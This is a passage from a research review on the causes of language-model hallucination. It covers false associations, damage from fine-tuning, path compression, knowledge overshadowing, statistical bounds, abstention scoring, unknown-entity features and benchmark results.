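*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (Peng, An and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about larger models. It reports that a linear map often connects a model's scores for related prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". When the map matches real relationships, it helps the model extend an updated fact correctly; otherwise it causes hallucinations.

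Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which patterns models extend. They replaced the answers in 70 known relations with arbitrary labels, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tuned 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on the labels for some subjects. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris might also give "crab" for Munich, without being given the rule that the labels stood for continents.

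Models generalised better on relations where a simple linear classifier could more accurately read the original answer from their activations before fine-tuning. Across relations within each model, the classifier's accuracy correlated with generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to recall the original answer. Large models thus seem most likely to extend a pattern that matches a distinction they already encode in a simple way. That could partly explain the uneven ranks in the earlier table, although the people in that experiment were new to the models.

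A pattern can mislead a model even if it has exceptions. Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and varied how often a surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100 million to a billion parameters on some of the profiles, then fine-tuned them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models declined to answer about people they had never seen. Their recall of familiar people also worsened, and larger models were no more resistant.

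### Sound induction or hallucination

It is disputable whether a model is hallucinating when it follows a regularity in its training data. In the experiment with large models, all four examples agreed in each of the five groups, which would have had a chance of about one in 30 billion if the second facts had been random. A careful statistician given only those data would also conclude that birthplace predicts programming language among these people. The scoring counts this prediction as correct too, because a low rank means that the model favours the answer the researchers assigned to that person.

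Mehri and Schütze set a very similar task and count the same behaviour as successful generalisation. They argue that language models are useful partly because they go beyond the facts in their data. In their example, a model that has learned that Mary grew up in France, attended French schools and writes books in French should assume that French is her native language. They think it may be misguided to expect a model to output only what is in its data or follows logically from it.

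*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likewise treats hallucination as part of the general problem of learning from examples, since an output that departs from the training samples may be either a fact or an error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) adds that anyone claiming a hallucination should first specify the reference world. For example, a person born in Brazil does code in Assembly in the world of the fine-tuning data, but in the real world birthplace predicts programming language only very weakly.

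However, the one-layer model's behaviour is hard to defend as sound induction. With one fully described person per group, the training data never give the languages of two people from the same city, so they never confirm that people in the same city speak the same language. Yet the factorised version reached a test loss of zero, which means it predicted with near-certainty the language of people described only by their city. The theorem's bound is also the same for one person out of four as for 25 out of 100, although 25 agreeing cases are much better evidence than one.

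The error is harder to justify in large models in another respect, because they were trained on a great deal of text about countries and programmers. A person who met four Brazilians who all coded in Assembly would be more likely to suspect an unusual sample than to conclude that Brazilians generally code in Assembly. But the ranks only compare ten candidates, so they can't establish whether the models would have stated the conclusion. A model can reasonably give "Assembly" a higher probability without asserting it.

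No rule in R leads from birthplace to programming language, so the answer is undetermined by this report's definitions. A model that states an answer as fact is guessing from a false association, but a hedged answer such as "Probably Assembly, judging by the others" would not be a hallucination. The dispute is therefore mostly about how confident the model's answer should be and how much its background knowledge should limit what it infers. A test can measure a model's tendency to overgeneralise by including relations that no rule connects.

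### New facts that damage old ones

Huang and colleagues connect their mechanism to a series of findings that fine-tuning on new facts causes errors elsewhere. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions made from Wikidata triples and varied the share of facts it did not know. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in repeated answers to ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A linear formula fitted the results well:

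accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the fine-tuning set. The harm appeared mostly late in training. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly. When they continued until it had learned all the new facts, it answered only 55.8% correctly. After equally long training on well-known facts, it answered 98.4% correctly.

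In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C, in equal proportions. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. The model had in effect learned the rule that the answer to an unfamiliar question is B or C, because the two occurred together in the training data.

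The same tendency can be useful. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

New facts can also leak into unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The researchers call this priming and measure it as the factor by which training multiplies a keyword's probability after prompts on the same theme that are otherwise unrelated to the text.

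The more surprising the keyword was beforehand, the more priming occurred. Priming was common when the model gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in its original sentence, and there was little above that. The pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text. Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism, but they found two ways to reduce the effect. Rewriting a text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of parameter updates cut the score by 96% in PaLM-2, and the model still learned the text.

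### One mechanism or several

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, point to a more specific cause of the damage. They first reproduced the earlier result with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned unknown facts, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known ones.

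They then taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, partly random names fell in between. The model learned all the new facts in every case, so a general shortage of storage space is unlikely to explain the loss. Training on unknown facts may teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows, but that alone would not explain the difference, since both kinds of name should then do similar harm.

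Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject, its key, to an answer. Learning a new fact about subject j changes the scores for an old subject h in proportion to the overlap of their keys:

change in score ∝ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The key for "Bergadena" overlaps strongly with the keys of real cities, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan slightly towards Greece. After enough such shifts, the model can stop answering Italy. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities during training, reduced the loss in the original experiment from about 15 points to 2.

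These are recall errors, because the model had already learned that Milan is in Italy. They also don't require the pattern that Huang and colleagues studied, in which people who share one fact also share another. That makes it doubtful that the mechanism Huang and colleagues describe accounts for all the harm from new facts. In both explanations, what a model learns about one subject spreads to others that it represents similarly. Raul comes to resemble Alice because the training data put them in the same city, while Bergadena resembles Milan from the start because of its name.

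## Skipped steps and common facts that replace the right answer

A model that has learned the right answer may still give a wrong one that is more strongly associated with something in the question. Suppose a model has learned that Birk, a Swedish company, is based in Lund, but most of its training text about Swedish companies mentions Stockholm. When asked where Birk is based, the model may answer "Stockholm". Such associations can also cause errors in multi-step reasoning or make a model disregard information in its prompt.

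### Paths that lose their middle

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, studied the problem on artificial graphs. They split 1,000 nodes into communities and made edges more likely within communities than between them. Each training example named a start node and an end node, then listed a shortest path between them. They trained six-layer Llama-style transformers from scratch on 90% of all such paths and tested them on the rest. A predicted path counted as correct only if every edge in it existed in the graph.

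The models soon found nearly all the paths, then got worse as training went on. In the runs the paper describes, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.85 with 50 communities but only from 1.0 to 0.98 with 10. The table shows averages over three runs, which differ slightly from those figures. Its third column shows the average number of edges per node that the settings imply if all communities are the same size.

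| Communities | Link probability within / between communities | Edges per node | Accuracy after 1 pass | After 7 passes | After 49 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 68 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.3 / 0.01 | 39 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| 50 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 21 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| 50 | 0.3 / 0.01 | 16 | 0.904 | 0.979 | 0.888 |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 21 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.831 |
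| 100 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 11 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.851 |

The most common mistake, which Dai and colleagues call path compression, was to jump to a node three hops away as if an edge led straight there. Its share of the errors grew during training. The invented edge is a false association between nodes that often occur on the same path. The model has seen the edges that make up the right path, so this is also a composition error, although here the model writes out its steps. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, which also occurred in two other architectures.

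Dai and colleagues conclude that graphs with many communities are more prone to path compression because models skip the nodes that connect one community to another. However, their graphs with more communities also had far fewer edges. In a sparse graph, paths tend to be longer and a wrong guess is less likely to match a real edge, so sparsity may explain much of the difference.

They also report that models tend to jump to well-connected nodes, but the tendency is slight. On one graph, the wrongly chosen nodes had about as many outgoing edges as the average node. Their average rose from 0.06 standard deviations below the graph's mean to 0.025 above it as accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

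Very long training taught models to combine facts in the grokking experiments described earlier, but here it made them worse. This may be because the tasks differ. A two-hop question asks only for the entity at the end of the chain, so a model can skip the node in between and still be correct, but a model that has to write the whole path must include that node.

### How a shortcut can beat a real edge

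Dai and colleagues suggest that models confuse being next on a path with being nearby. If many training paths run from Ada through one of her friends to Finn, then "Finn" often appears soon after "Ada". They describe the probability that the model moves from node x to node y as a mixture:

P(y | x) = λ₁W₁(x, y) + λ₂W₂(x, y) + …

Here Wₖ(x, y) is the probability that a random walk starting at x is at y after k steps. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to 1. A model that followed only real edges would have λ₁ = 1.

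Suppose Ada has edges to four friends, and each friend has one edge to Finn and one to somebody whom no other friend knows. A random step from Ada reaches each friend with probability 1/4. Two steps reach Finn with probability 4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2. If λ₁ is 0.6 and λ₂ is 0.4, then:

P(a particular friend | Ada) = 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15

P(Finn | Ada) = 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20

Finn is now the most probable next node, although Ada has no edge to Finn and real edges carry more weight overall. If only one friend had an edge to Finn, Finn's probability would be 0.4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.05 and the model would choose a friend. In general, a two-step shortcut beats a real edge if

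λ₂/λ₁ > 1 / Σ(1/d)

where the sum runs over all the nodes in between and d is each one's number of outgoing edges. In the example the sum is 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the shortcut wins whenever λ₂ is more than half of λ₁. Shortcuts are thus likeliest where many routes lead to the same node, or where the nodes in between have few other edges.

This account is plausible, but the researchers assumed the mixture and did not measure the weights in a trained model. The formula also omits the end node, although the prompt includes it and the right next step depends on it. The account does not explain why accuracy first rises and then falls either. That pattern would require the weight on distant nodes to grow during training, and the account gives no reason why it should.

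### Edges that the prompt rules out

Dai and colleagues used a much smaller graph to test whether models obey a prompt that allows only some of the edges they have memorised. It had ten nodes, with a 40% chance of an edge between any two. By leaving out nodes and edges, the researchers made 225,808 smaller graphs and almost four million examples. Each prompt listed the edges of one smaller graph, and the model had to find a path using only those. They measured accuracy in three ways:

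- Exist accuracy is the share of answers whose edges all belong to the ten-node graph, whether or not the prompt lists them.
- Global accuracy applies the same check when the prompt gives only a start and an end, and covers every pair of nodes that a path connects.
- Local accuracy is the share of answers that also keep to the edges in the prompt.

Subtracting local from exist accuracy gives the share of answers that use real edges but break the prompt's restrictions. Dai and colleagues call this error path reuse. With 20% of the data, exist and global accuracy rose first, and the model learned to follow the restrictions later. With 0.1% of the data, a few thousand examples, it never learned to follow them reliably. Global and exist accuracy stayed high for a long time, and the loss kept falling even on held-out examples, but local accuracy stopped improving.

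The order makes sense because all the examples come from the same ten nodes. A model can presumably reduce its loss a good deal by memorising that graph before it learns to use the list of edges in its input.

### From toy graphs to text

To see whether path compression also occurs in prose, Dai and colleagues made a graph of 500 fictional people linked by 40 kinds of relation. On one path, Kimberly King collaborated with Marlene Beck, who was a friend of Scott Cox, whose supervisor was Gary Murphy. A Gemini model turned each path into a story of about 80 words. The researchers trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on these stories, gave them a name to start from, and checked whether the people in each story the models generated appeared in an order the graph allowed.

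They divided the length of each generated path by the length of the true one, so a lower ratio means more skipping. The ratio peaked early in training, then settled at a lower level. It also declined in a small model trained on DocRED, a collection of real documents with a hand-made knowledge graph. The ratio measures omissions rather than hallucinations, since a story can move from King to Cox without mentioning Beck and without stating anything false.

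The researchers also tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning. They first trained a model on half of the paths in a 1,000-node graph, and its accuracy fell from 0.85 at the first checkpoint to 0.68 at the last. Supervised fine-tuning on correct paths then raised accuracy by at most about 0.2, and sometimes made the last checkpoint much worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using edges that exist, raised accuracy by up to about 0.3 and gave steadier results. The comparison favours reinforcement learning because the reward and the accuracy measure used the same criterion. Reinforcement learning of this kind also requires a complete list of true edges, which no developer has for ordinary facts.

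Dai and colleagues propose that path compression also contributes to the reversal curse. They suggest that a model at first gets from b back to a by an indirect path, which later training collapses. They did not test this idea, and the proof for a one-layer transformer showed that the curse can arise without such a path.

Path compression may not matter much in large models. In most of the graph experiments it appeared after many passes over the same data, while developers usually make only one or a few passes over ordinary text. A model may still see famous facts often enough, because they recur in many documents. The graph paths also contained no relation words. In a sentence that begins "Ada's employer is", the word "employer" should make a model less likely to jump ahead to "Lund", because a city is not an employer. If path compression happens in real text, it probably happens mostly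 in chains of similar things, such as people who know each other. The evidence for path reuse in large models is much stronger, since they often repeat a memorised answer after the prompt has changed the question.

### Common facts that overshadow rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied pairs of facts that share most of their wording but differ in frequency. In one of their data sets, five invented events took place in Dubai for every one in Istanbul. After fine-tuning, models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. The rare fact was in the training data, so these are recall errors, but a false association causes them.

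They measured the effect with a relative rate:

R = P(common answer | question about the rare fact) / P(common answer | question about the common fact)

Dividing by the second probability allows for models that have not fully learned even the common fact. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random strings of tokens and varied how often the common pattern occurred relative to the rare one, from 2:1 to 100:1. If P is that ratio, the results fitted the formula

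R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are fitted constants. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore increases R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula can't hold without limit, because R can hardly exceed 1.

R also grew with the share of the prompt that the two facts had in common, and with model size. The finding about size is less certain because the models above 2.8 billion parameters came from several families. When the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts about times, places and other matters, the curves from the random strings predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

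The evidence from pretrained models is more limited. Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo-7B, a model with public training text, and counted how often that text mentioned the combinations in their prompts. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, the model included Barack and Michelle Obama. The training text mentioned heterosexual marriages 15,446 times and homosexual ones 4,045 times. The paper lists only five such prompts and gives no error rates. For a prompt about female AI scientists, the researchers counted no mentions, yet the model correctly named Fei-Fei Li, so the count must have missed relevant text. These cases fit the direction the formula predicts but do not test its shape. The same is true of single examples from larger models, such as a Qwen model that named Yoshua Bengio as a very famous African researcher in machine learning.

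*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, hallucinations that come from strong associations arise mostly on popular subjects. A user who distrusts only answers about little-known people would miss most of them.

Famous wrong answers can also distract newer models in multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested models on 874 multi-hop questions, once with randomly chosen wrong options and once with wrong options whose Wikipedia pages had more views than the right answer's. With the more famous options, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller open models hardly changed, and Llama 3 8B rose slightly, from 44.9% to 45.5%. The researchers suggest that some famous options are easier to rule out because they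 have little to do with the question. Five of the smaller models missed some questions that they could answer without options. The researchers report that 99.8% of these errors went to a more famous option, but this means little because every wrong option in this version was more famous than the right one.

### Memorised answers that override the prompt

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave an early demonstration that memory can override a prompt. They replaced the main phrase of a premise with a random one, then asked models whether a conclusion followed from the new premise. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas. They separately asked each model whether the conclusion was true.

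LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly classify a conclusion as following from a random premise if they also classified the conclusion as true. The conclusion may well be true in such cases, but the premise does not support it. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did imply the conclusion by accident, so the labels were somewhat noisy.

Much stronger models still make this kind of mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer no longer depends on a trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9%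 on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

The researchers tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links the errors to memory more directly than the accuracy scores do, because a question that ends "How is this possible?" could encourage anyone to look for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. None of the models could reason at length before answering, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores probably overstate the problem in the best current systems.

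Prompting models to reason in writing helps, but they can still give a familiar answer instead of the right one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts for structured reasoning improved models' performance on altered logic puzzles, but they still did worse than on the originals. *ReverseMath* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer to a rewritten problem was −1. The model calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and changed its working to reach 20, the answer to the original problem. Models repeated original answers more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in their training data. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models recommended switching doors in a version of the Monty Hall problem where switching is wrong.

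The largest of these studies, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), found very little direct copying from memory. It replaced the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones, then asked the same questions about the original and altered texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score over all questions fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to those questions repeated the original fact.

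This is good evidence that models rarely ignore an unfamiliar text and recite a familiar one. It is weaker evidence about overshadowing, because the altered texts no longer contained the names that would prompt models to recall the original facts. Accuracy was lowest when Tighidet and colleagues replaced about half of the names and numbers, and it partly recovered when they replaced all of them. We would expect this pattern if memory interferes most when familiar names appear with unfamiliar facts, but the 1.0% to 3.2% range does not include those mixed texts.

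A model that has memorised the right answer can also abandon it when the prompt contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies and finds that models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time in one but followed the prompt 96% of the time in another. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence in the prompt. The first study only swapped a name in an existing text, while the second used fluent passages written to support the contrary answer. In a third study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction.

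## Questions whose answers the training data do not settle

A fact is undetermined if the training data neither state nor imply it. Better recall or reasoning cannot help a model answer a question about such a fact, so the mistake is to answer at all.

The training data can leave a question unsettled in three ways. The subject may be real but the attribute unrecorded, like Ada's favourite dish. The question may concern an event that happened after the training data end. Data that end in September 2023 can include the fact that Paris would host the 2024 Olympics, which the organisers had long since announced, but not who won the marathon, so any winner the model names is a guess. Finally, the subject may not exist, like Dora Quill.

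A model seldom has grounds to answer that Dora Quill does not exist, because an unfamiliar name may belong to a real person whom the training data never mention. It can safely answer only that it doesn't recognise the name.

### Why pretraining leads to guessing

To prove that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, Kalai and colleagues start from a set of |V| valid and |E| false plausible statements. Half the items in a test come from the training text, which the researchers assume contains no errors, and the other half are random false statements. Any language model can take this test if one labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. The theorem is:

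share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The proof of the theorem divides statements into likely ones, which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and unlikely ones. On the test, the model wrongly accepts the likely false statements and wrongly rejects the unlikely valid ones. The two halves of the test count equally, so twice the error rate is the share of false statements that are likely plus the share of training text that is unlikely. When generating text, the model produces likely false statements at least as often as their share of E, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. A well-calibrated model also produces unlikely statements about as often as the training text contains them. The valid ones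 among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest are false.

Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and gives every date for every person the same probability, 1/365,000. There are 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Every probability falls just below it, and the model rejects every statement. Half the test statements are valid, so its error rate is 50%. With δ = 0, the theorem then gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on the share of generated birthdays that are false. The actual share is 364/365, also 99.7%.

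δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce likely statements. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its δ is large because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model produced likely statements too often, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the training loss.

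The theorem also applies to facts that a model could derive. A model poorly suited to a task can do badly on the test even if the data contain a clear pattern, and composition errors would be errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its written reasoning, reliably finds the single D. A better model can remove such errors, but no model can work out a birthday that nobody recorded. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that one-off details cause unavoidable errors in pretraining, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

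### Estimating what the data leave out

For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how often questions concern facts missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good can estimate this frequency from the data themselves.

Suppose a small collection contains ten birthday notices, five for Einstein, three for Ada and one each for Cleo and Nils. If one removes a notice at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that it is Cleo's or Nils's, and the remaining nine then say nothing about that person. A random notice thus had a 20% chance of being new compared with the other nine, and the next notice to arrive should be new about as often. In general, let pᵢ be the probability that a notice concerns person i. After N notices:

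expected share of notices that are one-offs = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

expected probability that the next person is new = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The sums differ only by an extra factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term. This factor is close to 1 for rarely mentioned people, and often-mentioned people add almost nothing to either sum. According to classical results that Kalai and Vempala use, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for any distribution.

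If the next question concerns someone new and the model names a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The error rate of a model that always names a date should therefore be close to the share of one-offs. For birthdays, the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-offs. The correction terms matter unless the data set is very large. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7% for a million notices, but 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. For 100 million notices, its error rate need not exceed 20.1%.

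These percentages are shares of notices, not of people, and they assume that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will be higher. The theorem also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact and that every possible answer is equally likely. The second assumption suits birthdays better than most attributes. For example, a model can often predict someone's language from where they live, which is presumably how Hron and colleagues' models got some facts about unseen subjects right.

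### Abstaining, and how tests score it

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for well-calibrated base models, although many writers have concluded that they are inevitable in general. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer with them.

That refutes the strict claim, but such a program is far less useful than a language model. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In practice, the dispute is about how many right answers a model has to give up to avoid the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone will not end hallucination, because some questions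 are unanswerable for a model of any size, even with search.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to the way benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday at random therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

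Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this in the instructions. A model that is right with probability c then expects the following score if it answers:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2026 article calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations and proposes adding them to existing benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

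The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring. It does not measure how much benchmark scores have influenced developers' training. Recent models differ widely in how often they abstain, so developers evidently have considerable freedom over this.

### How a model can register that it does not know

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports one found using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise.

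The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the cases in between. In the middle layers, they found one feature that was active almost only for known entities and another that was active almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-entity features were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, although some of the titles may have appeared in the data earlier.

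Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The model normally declined to discuss a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented details about him when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. These interventions had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

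The unknown-entity feature also reduced later layers' attention to the entity's name, which they normally use to retrieve its attributes. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, so fine-tuning for chat apparently reused an existing signal.

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how such a signal might control the answer. In a conversation with a user, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The name "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity features, so the model can answer that he plays basketball. Because "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, the model replies that it has no definite record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

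This explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

A familiar name can also prevent a refusal when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson. Several known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. The model had apparently learned to recognise his name without learning any of his papers.

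A model can also recognise an entity and still be wrong about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model, when prompted in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering with entity features works on this false belief too. If refusal depends mainly on recognising the name, models should be especially prone to guess at unrecorded facts about famous people, a weakness that tests with invented names would miss.

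### Invented names

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on invented entities. They made 8,000 names by mixing parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against databases of real names. They also used language models to invent another 1,950 businesses, events and products, and searched the web to confirm that none existed. They then prompted the tested models for information about these entities as though they were real, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". A reply failed if it treated the name as real. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

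The table gives failure rates for six of the models. Its last column shows how often each model declined to answer in a separate test, which used questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
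| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

Llama 3.1 405B did best on invented names, but it also declined more than half of the answerable questions, so part of its success may be due to general caution. Caution cannot explain all of it, because Claude 3 Sonnet declined just as many answerable questions yet accepted about five times as many invented species and medicines. Declining an answerable question is the right response if the model has not retained the fact, but Bang and colleagues could not tell when this was the case.

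All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses, events and products. One likely reason, given in the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, is that species names follow such a rigid Latin-style format that a well-made fake looks authentic, even to some human readers.

The scoring is strict about partial caution. A Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. This rightly counts as a failure, because the model hedged only after inventing a fact. Gemma's scores are too favourable because it refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

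Testing models on real but obscure people is harder, because someone who knows the truth has to check the answers. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) solved this by checking what 29 models wrote about Monperrus's own life.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions and measures whether they abstain when they don't know the answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Because the questions have known answers, a wrong reply may be a recall error rather than a guess about a fact the training data don't settle.

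In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Scores have improved a great deal since. The table shows the model with the highest accuracy in each of three later rankings, the last from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The percentages of wrong answers are approximate because each is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Model | Ranking | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score |
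|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | later in 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

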